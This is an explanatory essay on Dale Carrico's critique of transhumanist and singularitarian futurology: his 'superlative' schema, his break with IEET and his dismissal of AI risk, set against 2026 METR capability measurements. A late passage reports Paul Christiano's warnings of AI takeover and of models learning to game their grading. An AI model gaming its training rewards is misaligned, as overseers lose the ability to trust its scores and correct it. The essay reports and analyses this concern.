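# Dale Carrico's critique of superlative futurology and singularitarianism

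## Who is Dale Carrico, and how did he come to oppose transhumanism?

Dale Carrico is an American rhetorician and a critic of futurism. From the mid-2000s he argued on his blog, Amor Mundi, that transhumanists and believers in a coming "singularity" take practical questions about technology (who pays for it, who gains, who decides) and turn them into a disguised religion. He called this kind of talk "superlative" and counted the early worry about superintelligent AI as an example. He called the organised movements the "Robot Cult". Most of the critique is in blog posts, some of which he later revised, and in the arguments in the comments, where people he attacked often replied. *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013), his essay for the journal *Existenz*, presents the critique in a more orderly way.

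Carrico received his doctorate from the Department of Rhetoric at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2005. He lectured there and also taught critical theory at the San Francisco Art Institute. In *Thinking What We Are Doing* (2017), he wrote that teaching art students had shaped his understanding of his subject more than anything else. His teaching centred on separating the literal from the figurative in a piece of language, then asking how the figures of speech affect the people who live with them. He read talk about technology the same way. In the syllabus for a 2017 Berkeley summer course, he asked how talk of artificial intelligence affects law and culture, for instance whether it helps to excuse unaccountable algorithms. He set aside whether artificial intelligence is logically possible or within engineers' reach. His students were to watch *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, a 1970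 film about a defence computer that seizes power, and discuss Vernor Vinge's essay on the singularity the next day. Carrico had strong opinions about whether a superintelligent machine can be built, but his work often dealt with the effects of talking about one instead.

### Transhumanism and the singularity in the mid-2000s

Transhumanism is the movement that favours using technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. Many of its adherents in the 1990s were free-market libertarians, but by the mid-2000s it also had a visible left wing. In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the bioethicist James Hughes founded a think tank, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), where much of that left wing gathered. In slides from 2004 and 2005, IEET described the goal of transhumanism as a society in which individuals may choose technology to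 live longer, happier and smarter lives, with more control over them. It also argued that if disease is a deviation from a desired norm, then age, death and stupidity are diseases. Carrico would spend years questioning the word "desired". In 2013, he objected that nobody can sensibly call a change an enhancement without saying for whom, toward what outcome, and at what cost and risk.

The singularity is the imagined point at which machines smarter than humans appear and change the world faster than people can foresee. A singularitarian expects it and thinks that preparing for it or steering it matters greatly. Carrico noticed that people used the word "singularity" in two ways. Some meant little more than a feeling that everything was speeding up toward an unknowable transformation. Others made more specific claims about artificial intelligence overtaking human problem-solving, which he thought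 were usually still exaggerated. People also disagreed about how many transhumanists were singularitarians. Hughes described them as a subculture within the movement. Carrico answered in *james hughes flogs for robot cult* (2009), without offering a count, that an overwhelming majority of transhumanists held some version of the belief. A commenter under the post, also without a count, said that less than half were really concerned about the singularity.

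The most important organisation on this side was the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, at first to speed up the development of AI. It later turned to the dangers of superintelligence, and later still became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky wanted what he called "Friendly AI", a superintelligent AI designed to be reliably good for humanity. The idea had changed quickly. In the comments under Carrico's post *A Superlative Schema* (2007), a reader signing as jimf, who had once been attracted to these ideas but was by then scornful of them, recalled three phases. In the first, AI was the next stage in the evolution of intelligence, whatever became of humans. In the second, it was humanity's rescuer, so every delay meant more deaths. In the third, AI was itself the main danger, and the task was to prove mathematically that a design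 would be friendly. This summary comes from a hostile source, but another commenter, friendlier to Yudkowsky, agreed that his views had changed and thought they had improved.

### Technoprogressive politics

Carrico wrote from the democratic left. His blog, Amor Mundi, carried the slogan "Using technology to deepen democracy, using democracy to ensure technology benefits us all", and he defined both terms broadly in the version of *A Superlative Schema* posted there. Technology included techniques of education, agitation, organisation and legislation, and democracy included accountable government, the nonviolent settling of disputes, and everyday commerce on terms that people can understand and agree to.

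Carrico (2004), in *The Trouble with "Transhumanism"*, called this position "tech-progressivism", which soon became "technoprogressive", and he used the name for several years. He defined it as active support for technological development, and for people modifying their own bodies and minds, provided that legitimate and accountable authorities regulated development so that the people it affected shared its costs, risks and benefits fairly. He contrasted it with "bioconservatism", which opposes such modification in the name of nature. In *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia* (2005) he found bioconservatives both among religious conservatives and among deep ecologists on the left. In 2004 he thought that most people would feel the pull of each side from time to time, and that reasonable people on both sides opposed unsafe and undemocratic development.

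Carrico also knew of a predecessor, the "technorealists" of the late 1990s, who had tried to find a position between techno-utopianism and hostility to machines. They criticised technology the way a food critic criticises food. In *technorealism and technoprogressivism* (2005), Carrico regretted that the label had not lasted and claimed several of its writers, including Paulina Borsook and Douglas Rushkoff, as broadly technoprogressive.

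Consent was central to Carrico's medical politics. He called for "informed, nonduressed consent", meaning that a patient knows what a treatment involves and that nobody has forced the choice. The same phrase appears in an essay that IEET published in February 2007, which describes progress as having two dimensions, one of them people's growing say over public decisions and over their own bodies and ways of life. Carrico wanted consent to cover "non-normalizing" medicine too, meaning treatment that leaves a person less like the usual human pattern. In the 2009 post he accused both transhumanists and bioconservatives of a de facto eugenics. *james hughes flogs for robot cult* argues that transhumanists identify with a superior human whom engineers might one day produce, while bioconservatives identify with a natural human whom bans might preserve. He thought both camps thereby turned away from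 the varied people who exist. He defended disabled people who regard their atypical lives as worth living and do not want anyone to correct them, and he extended the same principle to abortion and recreational drugs.

In *advice to sad robot cultist* (2013), Carrico told a reader that anybody can use effective healthcare, campaign for wider access to it and ask for more public research without joining a futurist movement, or "Robot Cult" as he called it. He added that disability activists, trans activists and campaigners for universal healthcare were already doing that work, and that he did not see transhumanists contributing much to it.

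Carrico also constantly used the term "peer-to-peer". He took it from computer networks in which users exchange material without a central distributor, and applied it to any arrangement in which people produce, check and correct knowledge together in the open. He preferred such arrangements to what he called industrial, broadcast and professional models of authority, and he wanted the state to pay for them. On a panel with Hughes at a 2005 congress of the US Basic Income Guarantee Network, he defended a version of basic income that he sometimes called "pay-to-peer". It would subsidise citizens' criticism and creative work, and return to the public some of the wealth that owners were capturing through automation and outsourcing.

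Carrico's slogans drew on Hannah Arendt, the German-American political theorist. In remarks that appear in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*, he called her his hero and explained that he had named the blog after her motto, *amor mundi*, love of the world. He also borrowed her description of the thinker's job in politics, "thinking what we are doing", from *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt treats plurality as the basic fact of political life in that book, meaning that many different people, not a single "Man", inhabit the world, and politics is what goes on among them. People acting together cannot impose a finished design as a craftsman does on his material, because the others have their own purposes and will respond.

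In *A Superlative Schema*, Carrico defines politics as reconciling the conflicting wishes of people who must share one world. On this view, a plan for the future of humanity is mistaken even if the engineering works, because it treats a disagreement among many parties as a design problem with one answer. He applied this argument even to causes he liked. When a commenter under the same post suggested vegetarianism as an ideology worth spreading across the world, Carrico replied that no one holds the key to history, that people give up meat for reasons of ethics, health or purity, and that he would not be pleased to see one version of vegetarianism displace the rest.

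The critique's most durable argument, which comes from Arendt, is that a diversity of people ought to decide what becomes of a technology. It is durable because it does not depend on any forecast about what machines will do, but it also cannot show how powerful a technology will be.

### From IEET fellow to critic

Carrico began criticizing transhumanism while he was still an ally of the movement. He became IEET's Human Rights Fellow in 2004, as a doctoral candidate, and in 2006 he chaired its Stanford conference on human enhancement technologies and human rights. In December 2004 he published an essay with IEET that had "trouble" in its title. At that stage he objected chiefly to the label "transhumanist". He argued that knowing somebody is a transhumanist about reproductive cloning does not tell you what that person thinks about space elevators, mass automation or strong AI. He added that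 most people would hear either "transhumanist" or "luddite" as an insult.

Two passages in that essay show how far he later moved. In one, he calmly considers "superlative technologies such as rejuvenation medicine or molecular manufacturing" as things that might offer more ways of being human. He would later use "superlative" as an accusation, but here it was an ordinary description. In the other, he defines his own position by its support for technological development "in general". By October 2007 he was telling readers that nothing is gained by being for or against technology at a level of generality where no technologies exist. In 2013 he wrote that there is "no such thing as technology", only particular devices and techniques with particular winners and losers, a principle that rules out his 2004 definition. He kept his hopes for medicine after he lost patience with the movement. In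 the 2007 comments he was still counting on "consensual rejuvenation" as a carrot, and catastrophic climate change as a stick, to bring people round to democratic cooperation.

Carrico conceded that the groups he was attacking were marginal. In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007) he gave two main reasons for criticizing them anyway. The first was that their ideas suit corporate and military elites, who can borrow them in diluted form. This argument needs evidence that elites actually borrowed the ideas, but in that post he mostly pointed to similarities. The second was that an extreme version of a doctrine makes it easier to see how the respectable version works, much as Ayn Rand's novels clarify the free-market policies of officials who may never have read her. That reason would hold even if nobody in power had ever heard of transhumanism.

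IEET continued to host him while he wrote this. On 27 October 2007, a day after *A Superlative Schema* appeared on Amor Mundi, the institute republished it as *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology* (2007). The following month it published a transhumanist's defence against the charge of superlativity. IEET dates Carrico's fellowship from 2004 to 2008 in the author note beneath its copy of the *Schema*, but gives no reason for its end. Carrico's later explanations concern his vocabulary, tone and disagreements with the movement, and do not make clear whether he resigned, IEET let him go or the appointment ran out.

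In February 2009, Carrico responded to an essay in which James Hughes defended a democratic transhumanism. He agreed with much of it. Both men wanted a basic income and disliked apocalyptic talk about the singularity, and Carrico called Hughes's progressive positions "delightful". But he objected to Hughes's role in the transhumanist movement. According to *james hughes flogs for robot cult*, Hughes was crediting transhumanism with a policy that only a tiny minority of transhumanists supported, while disowning as marginal a belief that nearly all of them shared. Carrico also rejected Hughes's idea of a "big tent" that could hold liberals, conservatives, greens and anarcho-capitalists. He argued that people with such different politics would disagree about what counts as a technology and what it is for, so an alliance that ignored these differences would end up serving the authoritarian right,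 whatever its left-wing members intended.

The quarrel between Carrico and Hughes depends partly on a fact about the membership that neither could demonstrate. The big-tent argument does not depend on that fact, but it does assume that a mixed alliance drifts rightward. A reformer in Hughes's position could reply that leaving would only speed the drift.

Carrico also gave up the word "technoprogressive". *Dale Carrico on Technoprogressive Politics*, published by the P2P Foundation, quotes at length a December 2012 post in which he explained that he stopped using the word when he realised transhumanists were using it as public relations to make their message respectable. He also blamed himself for adopting such a label at all, because he now thought any label of this kind invites people to adopt an identity, which distracts them from the concrete work of determining who bears which costs and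 risks. He thought the left needed to understand science and technology but did not need a separate politics of technology. In 2015 he said that he had softened his early criticisms in the hope of talking a few scholarly socialists out of the worst of transhumanism, and that he was still suffering the consequences of having thought transhumanists could be educated. He also said that he had been criticising the movement for more than twenty years, which would mean he started well before IEET existed.

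Others continued to use the word "technoprogressive" after Carrico stopped using it. *What is a Technoprogressive?* (Treder, 2009) explains the position to IEET's readers and quotes a Wikipedia definition whose central sentence matches Carrico's 2004 definition almost word for word. In November 2014, many of the leading transhumanist organisations signed a "Technoprogressive Declaration". In the copy of the *Schema* on IEET's site, Carrico still refers to "my Technoprogressive formulations", which became "my own formulations" in the revised version on Amor Mundi.

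## What does Carrico mean by "superlative" futurology?

Carrico uses "futurology" for all efforts to predict and promote "The Future", from corporate forecasts to transhumanism. He calls it "superlative" when futurologists inflate a practical aim, such as better medicine, into a promise that people will transcend the human condition. He argues that superlative claims draw their credibility from science and their emotional force from religion, while the people making them deny the religious influence and neglect the public, collaborative work that the science depends on.

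### The 2007 schema

Carrico set out the idea in October 2007 as a set of correspondences. The table gives them in the wording of IEET's copy.

| Attribute of God | Superlative promise | Practical work it borrows from |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscience | Superintelligence | Warranted knowledge |
| Omnipotence | Superlongevity | Consensual healthcare |
| Omnibenevolence | Superabundance | Commonwealth |

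Warranted knowledge means beliefs that have stood up to testing and criticism. Consensual healthcare means medicine based on informed, unforced consent. Commonwealth means public investment and shared resources.

Theologians have long had trouble reconciling the three attributes in the first column. If God already knows everything that will happen, it is hard to see how he could still act, and perfect goodness is hard to reconcile with allowing suffering that he knows about and could prevent. Carrico concluded that no technology could deliver such powers, even in principle. He compared futurists to a child who cannot picture an infinite God and so imagines an old man with a long beard in a stone chair. Both replace an impossible idea with one they can picture, and their feelings about the first carry over to the second.

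On this account, a superlative takes its meaning from the practical term and its emotional force from the religious one. Superlongevity would consist of things that researchers, doctors and health services do, but Carrico argues that it thrills people in a way that a blood-pressure drug does not because it promises release from death. He thought the practical work suffered from this combination. People build, pay for and argue about healthcare together, but in its superlative form it becomes a technical means for individuals to escape their limits.

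Carrico traced the appeal of superlative futurology to a fear of "finitude and contingency", which rapid technological change makes worse. In remarks published by the P2P Foundation, he added that superlative stories reduce complicated developments to a simple drama, which suits lazy readers and media.

Anyone can check this mechanism's claim about sense by asking advocates what they would count as progress. The claim about passion is about people's motives, and Carrico supported it by interpreting futurists' writing, which is weaker evidence than a study of the believers would be.

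He later changed some of the terms in the revised *A Superlative Schema*. "Supercapacitation", a vast increase in what a person can do, replaces superlongevity as the counterpart of omnipotence, though Carrico notes that it often amounts to superlongevity. "Reasonableness" replaces warranted knowledge and covers moral, legal and commercial judgement as well as science. "Civitas", a culture based on consent, replaces consensual healthcare.

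### From medicine to immortality

Carrico supported medical research and expected a lot from it. In a post on the physicist Richard Jones, Carrico (2007) objected to the "Technological Immortalists", who thought that people already alive might escape death through genetic therapies, cryonics or mind uploading. Each of these is further from ordinary medicine than the one before. A genetic therapy has a living patient, and doctors can test whether it works. Cryonics preserves a body at −196 °C after death, in the hope that future doctors can revive and cure the person. According to Centauri Dreams' *Do You Really Want to Live Forever?* (2024), a little over 200 people have chosen cryonics with Alcor, the best-known provider, and another 200 with the Cryonics Institute. Carrico called cryonics a form of "corpse disposal", an alternative to burial or cremation. Uploading would do without the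 body altogether by transferring a person's mind to a computer.

A writer in Philosophy Now explains why people who start out wanting longer lives so often end up wanting to upload their minds. Repaired bodies still wear out, and a few hundred extra years are tiny compared with eternity, so anyone who really wants immortality has to give up the body. This fits Carrico's diagnosis, since someone who only wanted more healthy years would have no reason to upload.

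Carrico objected to uploading mostly on cultural grounds. In the 2013 essay, he linked uploading to a wider preference for the digital over the material, which he also saw in economies that favoured finance over production. Some other objections do not depend on anyone's motives. *Personal Ontology* (2024), a book about what persons are, argues that copying someone's mental states to a computer probably would not move that person there, whichever theory of persons is true.

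He also thought loose talk about long life was already hurting people. He complained that US senators were citing futurologists to justify raising the ages for retirement and Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans, although life expectancy at retirement was not rising nearly as fast for people who work for a living. He gave no names or figures, but it is plausible, and easy to check, that forecasts of longer lives are used to justify cutting benefits for people who will not live longer.

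### From materials science to the end of scarcity

The second case begins with research on molecular-scale materials, which Carrico called "enormously exciting". The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed going much further, to molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products from molecular parts. Transpolitica's *Towards abundant materials*, part of a transhumanist manifesto, uses "superabundance" approvingly and says nanotechnology will end worries about shortages. Carrico grouped such promises with earlier ones, including nuclear power "too cheap to meter". In 2007 he quoted with approval Jones's remark that transhumanists did not realise how few informed outsiders found the full version of molecular manufacturing plausible.

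Carrico's main argument about abundance would stand even if the machines worked. In a 2009 post, he pointed out that people's aspirations can each be possible and still rule one another out, so reconciling them would still take politics. People cannot leave a coastline wild and also build on it, or both permit and forbid the same medical treatment, however cheap goods become. *Policy and Prospects*, from the Foresight Institute, an organisation that promotes nanotechnology, contains a good example of the hope he had in mind. It imagines a Japan that still makes only small quantities of molecular devices but plans eventually to make almost anything cheaply from common materials, and so hopes to end its dependence on foreign trade, foreign food and "foreign politics". But ending that trade would be a large political event for every country that sells Japan food and raw materials.

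Carrico also used automation as a historical example. It was supposed to bring general prosperity and more leisure, but he argued that without strong unions and progressive taxation, the gains went to the richest people and most others became less secure. On the related question of who decides, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2008) pointed out in *Talkin' 'Bout a (Nanotechnological) Revolution* that most people would be outraged to learn that an unelected group of political revolutionaries planned to reshape society as radically as enthusiasts say nanotechnology will.

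These arguments show that abundance cannot end political conflict, but it might end some conflicts. Many disputes are about food, housing and energy, and would matter less if they cost almost nothing. Some advocates are also more careful than Carrico's account suggests. Foresight Institute's *What sort of abundance will nanotechnology bring?* explains that diamonds would become cheap, because carbon is plentiful, but that gold would stay scarce, because no rearrangement of other atoms produces it. Carrico's argument is much stronger against people who expect abundance to let them avoid politics than against people who expect it to reduce poverty.

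### Technologies, marketing and "The Future"

*Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains* (2013) places the schema in a wider account of how people talk about technology. Carrico argued that there are only particular technologies and no "technology" in general, so nobody can sensibly say that technology as a whole is accelerating. Some lines of research speed up while others stall or disappear. Similarly, he argued that progress is always progress toward some end. Teaching that raises exam scores, for example, may count as an improvement to some people, but not to someone who wanted pupils to learn to think critically. People who talk about progress in general avoid saying which end they have chosen and who disagrees with it. The argument works well against sweeping slogans, but it does not apply to a claim that one particular technology is improving quickly.

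Carrico thought that futurists also avoided the question of ends by calling their preferred outcomes inevitable. The transhumanist Giulio Prisco (2015) rejected that charge in *The Marxist and Christian Roots of Transhumanism*, calling it a "tired old strawman" to say that transhumanists believe technology is destiny. But Carrico did have examples, such as the singularitarian writer Michael Anissimov, who had described superlongevity, superintelligence and superabundance as "seemingly inevitable" as long as civilisation kept progressing and avoided catastrophe or dictatorship.

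The essay also distinguishes superlative futurology from the mainstream kind, which Carrico found in World Bank reports, think-tank papers, boardroom presentations and TED talks. He regarded mainstream futurology as a form of marketing. He argued that a "trend" is a story about the past, projected forward as if it had a force of its own, and that a "scenario" is science fiction without the plot or characters, in which the audience is supposed to imagine itself. He also counted military promotion as mainstream futurology, such as a US Air Force recruitment advertisement that combined exploding space stations with the claim that it was not science fiction. Superlative futurology uses the same exaggeration but promises personal transcendence. Carrico saw a plan to live for ever, for example, as a stronger version of the sales pitch for an anti-ageing cream. Superlative futurology also often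 comes with membership organisations and revered leaders.

He had found an early example of the mainstream kind in a 1929 book by Henry Ford. Ford wrote that machinery was doing what preaching had failed to do, and that aeroplanes, radio and film would soon lead to a "United States of the World". In *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?*, Carrico pointed out the religious features of the passage: the preacher, the disappearance of all limits, and the shift from "soon" to "Ultimately it will surely come!" Ford was not a marginal figure, so the example supports Carrico's view that respectable people talk this way too.

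Jones suggested how the two kinds of futurology are connected. In a passage that Carrico (2015) quoted approvingly in *Richard Jones on My Critique of Transhumanist/Singularitarian Futurisms*, Jones observed that Silicon Valley's rich treat transhumanist claims with respect, and that people can make a good living by telling the powerful that they deserve their power and will have more of it. Levin (2024), in *Transhumanism Is Dangerously Unradical*, argued that transhumanism reflects attitudes common in the wider culture, including too much reliance on technology to solve human problems, a refusal to accept vulnerability, and growing perfectionism. Levin's version is easier to defend than Carrico's because it does not require anyone to be selling anything. Carrico claimed that both kinds share something close to fraud, but resemblances between texts cannot establish dishonesty.

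Carrico coined the term "supernative" for bioconservatives' appeals to nature. He thought bioconservatives and transhumanists depended on each other. In his view, bioconservatives look back to a natural order that never existed, and they tend to believe transhumanists' boasts about a future that never will. His example was C. S. Lewis, who warned in *The Abolition of Man* that a class of "Conditioners" would one day remake human nature. Carrico agreed with Lewis that what we call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. But he thought Lewis took the Conditioners' coming mastery far too seriously, and he noted that Lewis had counted contraception among the threats to human dignity. Carrico made an early version of this pairing in *Technocentrism, Technophilia, and Technophobia*, where he observed that bioconservatives defend a "natural" body while free-market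 futurists defend a "natural" market. He did not consider every objection to a technology supernative, since people who oppose a treatment because it is unsafe or unfair are judging it on its merits.

Carrico's last distinction is between "futurity" and "The Future". Futurity, an idea he took from Arendt, is the openness of the present, which exists because many different people are still contesting what happens next. "The Future" is a single picture that one group projects from its own hopes and fears. As evidence, he pointed to how little the transhumanist picture had changed. In 2007 he noted that Ed Regis's *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, from 1990, and Damien Broderick's *The Spike*, which he dated twelve years later, described much the same future with much the same cast. Jones similarly complained that transhumanists had "just one fixed vision of the future". This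 sameness is surprising among people who expect unimaginable change, but it does not by itself show that they are closed-minded, because a prediction can also stay the same for decades if nothing has happened to refute it.

### Truism or error?

Anissimov accepted Carrico's three terms and said he openly embraced them as goals. Carrico replied in 2009 that if Anissimov meant only that healthcare, software and manufacturing should improve, almost everybody already agreed, and nobody needed to join a movement to say so. If he meant something at odds with what researchers in those fields were actually doing, he could not claim the authority of their science. Carrico added that the three were not really goals, because they had no definite effect on what anyone did beyond showing that the speaker belonged to a subculture. For example, hearing that medicine will one day deliver superlongevity does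 not help anyone trying to cure a disease.

The dilemma is effective against slogans, and Carrico's own paraphrases, such as "Let's have everything we want at no cost", are slogans. But an aim may be "at odds with" what scientists have established either because it contradicts their findings or because it goes beyond them. Many research aims are of the second kind, in that they are specific, ambitious and unproven.

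Drexler's side may have been wrong about molecular manufacturing, but its claims were not truisms, and they were specific enough for a physicist to dispute on physical grounds. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use?* explains that Jones agreed with Drexler that the molecular machinery in living things proves a powerful nanotechnology is possible. He disagreed about what kind, because that machinery works in water, where the physics is very different from that of steel machine tools. In a later exchange, Foresight Institute's *Debate with Soft Machines continues* reports that Jones questioned whether general-purpose manufacturing made sense and argued that making things was only a small part of what people need from nanotechnology. Drexler's side replied that everything else would require better tools for making things.

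Carrico could point out that no scientific consensus had formed around such projects and that they had little serious grant money. In 2009 this was a fair reason to doubt them and to object when supporters presented them as settled science, but it did not mean that they conflicted with science.

Long-range expectations can also affect decisions today. An anonymous commenter under *A Superlative Schema* argued that if there is a good chance that today's five-year-olds will have healthy lives of a thousand years or more, and that today's fifty-year-olds will not, there is a stronger case for spending the next dollar of a health budget on saving five-year-olds. Carrico answered that he had nothing against models or foresight, provided that people considered several scenarios and gave most weight to what was present or close at hand. That is sensible advice, but he thereby concedes that a belief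 about extreme longevity can bear on policy, so it matters how likely the belief is to be true.

### Does a religious shape make a belief false?

Anne Corwin, who blogged about longevity and casually called herself a transhumanist, told Carrico in the same comments that his comparison with an all-powerful God made a lot of sense to her. But she did not think superlongevity matched omnipotence, because somebody could live for a very long time and still be killed by a truck. Carrico replied that he was describing correlations, not exact parallels. Ordinary longevity looks much like healthcare, he said, but superlongevity stands in for a wish to be all-powerful, much as the bearded old man stands in for God. He admitted that he was "still tinkering with the details". His change to supercapacitation gave omnipotence a better match, though he did not say whether Corwin's comment prompted it.

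The reply leaves the schema rather loose, because if the correspondences need not be exact, it is hard to say what would count against them. The same comment thread includes Broderick's earlier remark, from a transhumanist mailing list, that any conscious being consists of parts and things made of parts can always break apart, so an immortality that rules out death is a contradiction. So one of the writers Carrico cited for the standard transhumanist vision had explicitly rejected its godlike version. Another commenter insisted that the "unapologetically superlative" expected to outlast the universe. Both kinds of futurist evidently existed, and the schema fits the "unapologetically superlative" much better.

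The three promises also have a simpler explanation. *Transhumanism*, a 2019 dissertation, groups transhumanist aims by the limits they challenge, which are mortality, ignorance and suffering. Anyone listing the main troubles of human life might name these, with or without a theology. Knowledge, health and shared wealth, Carrico's own practical terms, address the same troubles, so they match the divine attributes as neatly as the superlative terms do. Resemblance to religion is therefore not enough to distinguish a superlative aim from a sensible one.

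Prisco put the general objection in the 2007 comments, saying he had never given religion much importance and so felt free to consider interesting ideas "for their own sake, regardless of possible religious analogies". Carrico called this naive, arguing that nobody considers an idea without being influenced by unconscious motives, history and figures of speech. He may well be right, but this applies to everyone, including critics of transhumanism, and it does not establish whether any particular prediction is true, since a cure may work even if people hope for it out of terror of death.

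Carrico's narrower position survives the objection. He said he disapproved of religiosity only when people pass it off as science, and he had no quarrel with those who enjoyed imagining immortality as they might enjoy a novel. On this view, the religious pattern is a reason to look harder at the evidence, because people are bad at judging claims they strongly want to believe. Jones gave technical reasons for doubting molecular manufacturing before suggesting "group-think and wishful thinking" to explain why transhumanists were so attached to it. A writer in The Philosophical Salon similarly argues that critics who expose the commercial motives behind life extension will persuade few people unless they also examine the goal itself.

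## Why did he reject singularitarian thinking about AI risk?

Carrico gave four reasons for rejecting the singularitarians' concern with superintelligent AI. He thought that AI was not coming, that the Singularity Institute was not a serious scientific body, that greater intelligence would not solve problems caused by politics, and that talk of an emergency would hand decisions to experts, companies and armed forces. These reasons are independent, so somebody could expect powerful AI within a few years and still worry, as Carrico did, about who would take charge of it.

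### The claim that AI was not coming

In his 2013 essay, Carrico wrote that the champions of AI had "always only failed" when they expected it to arrive soon. He blamed their idea of intelligence, which he thought left out the intuitive, social and bodily sides of human thinking and how history shapes it. He added that the brain is "much more like a gland than it is like a ...".

He also objected to the way futurists used Moore's Law. Gordon Moore had observed that the number of transistors on a chip roughly doubled every two years. Others turned this into a rule that chip performance doubles at about the same rate, and many futurists inferred that this would inevitably lead to AI, then human-level AI, then superhuman AI. Carrico called Moore's Law their "destiny engine". He argued that if the ideas behind AI were wrong, faster chips would not fix them, and would be about as likely to become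 superintelligent as a growing pile of sand or abacuses.

Carrico saw warnings about superintelligence as a way of coping with AI's failure to arrive. In *Artificial Intelligence as Alien Intelligence*, written after Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking had made headlines with their warnings, he described how believers in AI responded to that failure. Some settled for writing useful software, some insisted that the original programme would still succeed, and others made a bigger claim, warning that a superintelligence would soon end human history.

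Carrico still held this view in January 2016, when he wrote in a post about the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky that "AI has never yet arrived" (Carrico, 2016). His last known argument about AI is a series of thirty tweets from 24 April of that year, which he collected as *techniques of futurity against future* (2016). There he wrote that no intelligent artefacts had ever existed, and that AI would bring neither a singularity nor a "robocalypse". Although the second claim is a prediction, he said in the next tweet that this was not "a matter of competing Future predictions", because he was objecting to the way such predictions crowd out politics. Apart from the questions in his 2017 syllabus, he does not appear to have published anything about AI since, so he has left no known verdict on modern language models.

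The claim failed as a forecast, because AI models can now do work that Carrico's abacuses could not. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the figure on its tasks had been about an hour. Models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. However, most of METR's tasks involve software, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable.

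METR also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Carrico's objection to Moore's Law applies to anyone who treats that trend as a law, since past doublings do not guarantee the next one. But the 27 hours is a measurement of what models can already do, so it would remain valid even if progress stopped. Carrico was right that more transistors alone would not produce AI, because engineers also needed training methods and data. But he mistakenly treated a good argument against inevitability as a reason to think AI unlikely.

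Someone who agrees with Carrico could reply that these programs are still not intelligent. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) makes the related argument that people use the term as if it named a coherent set of technologies, existing or soon to exist, when it does not. She may be right, and her argument is a good reason to ask which system somebody means, but it does not reduce the danger from any particular system. A program that can break into a company's network can do so whatever people call it, and without a body or any feeling for history.

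### The standing of the Singularity Institute

In August 2009 Carrico wrote of the Singularity Institute and the SENS Foundation, which promoted research on reversing ageing, that "these are not serious organizations." He said that serious peer-reviewed publications did not cite their leading figures and that their projects had no serious grant money. He thought that only a member of the movement would call Yudkowsky a leader in any scientific field. He was kinder to Bostrom, describing him as the nearest thing to a sane singularitarian and one of the "genial intellectuals" who often had interesting things to say.

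He also thought that loose talk about AI had already done some harm. Following the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he blamed it for bad software that is presented as thinking for its users and makes decisions they dislike.

Citations and grants are reasonable ways to judge whether an organisation belongs to the scientific mainstream, though Carrico gave no figures for either. But a group that studies a neglected question will usually have few of both, so they are a poor measure of whether it has noticed a real problem.

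By late 2026, people with much stronger scientific credentials were giving similar warnings. Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets': the Hinton Lectures ring a three-year alarm bell...* (November 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". At the same event, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that superintelligence was closer than expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

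A critic can no longer dismiss the concern by pointing to the people who hold it, though their reputations do not prove them right or make the Singularity Institute of 2009 a serious research body in retrospect. Christiano's reason for concern is also fairly mundane. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Researchers can look for that behaviour in existing models without holding any view about the singularity.

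### Could a smarter machine solve political problems?

In July 2007 the futurist Jamais Cascio suggested a bumper sticker modelled on one that reads "The Rapture Is Not an Exit Strategy". A commenter's alternative became the title of Carrico's post *The Singularity Won't Save You* (2007), which was partly a reply to Michael Anissimov, who had defended the singularitarian view in the same comments. Anissimov argued that smarter beings would find better ways to run a sustainable civilisation, such as manufacturing without by-products, solar panels in space and fusion power. He said they would also invent and build these things much faster than the most competent humans, and discover technologies that nobody can yet imagine.

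Carrico replied that people already had enough intelligence to do such things, especially when they worked together. He blamed their failure to do them on the "heartless, greedy, short-term, anti-democratic politics of incumbency", by which he meant the power of those who benefit from present arrangements. He wrote that without good democratic politics "even Robot Gods would not 'save us'", and that with better politics people would no longer feel they needed saving.

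Carrico was right that a clever plan does not settle who pays for it or who gives something up. But he went too far in saying that people could already do everything on Anissimov's list. Nobody in 2007 had a working fusion power station, and greed was not the only reason. New technology can also change a political fight. If clean power becomes cheaper than coal, for example, coal companies lose customers even where they keep all their influence over the government.

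A different gap in Anissimov's argument matters more for AI risk. He assumed that the smarter beings would want to run a civilisation that suits humans, and Yudkowsky's Friendly AI project existed because a superintelligence might not want that. Carrico's reply is effective against the hope that a superintelligence will rescue humanity, but it does not address the fear that one will do harm. If anything, it adds to that fear, because governments that cannot manage today's technologies fairly are unlikely to do well with a much more powerful one.

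### Who takes charge in an emergency?

Carrico's political objection was that singularitarians used the speed of change to justify doing without public deliberation, precaution and regulation. In the 2007 post, he wrote that they had two answers to the worry that this was undemocratic. Some trusted the superintelligence to be a saviour. Others said the threat was so urgent that a few experts would have to decide, reluctantly, on everyone's behalf, which Carrico thought made the singularitarians themselves the saviours.

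Carrico did not expect the singularitarians to get far on their own. If they ever came close to building their "silly Robot Army", he joked, they would end up in jail for terrorism or working for the military. He worried more that powerful people would borrow their arguments, and he gave six reasons why neoliberals and neoconservatives would find them attractive. The arguments could be used to justify bypassing democracy and spending more on military research. They relied on fear, a method that had worked before. They also fit old conservative beliefs in the special destiny of the West and in an elite that guards true knowledge, and a newer belief in "spontaneous order" and natural markets. Carrico said the columnists Thomas Friedman and William Safire and the blogger Glenn Reynolds were already moving toward such views, but he did not quote any of them.

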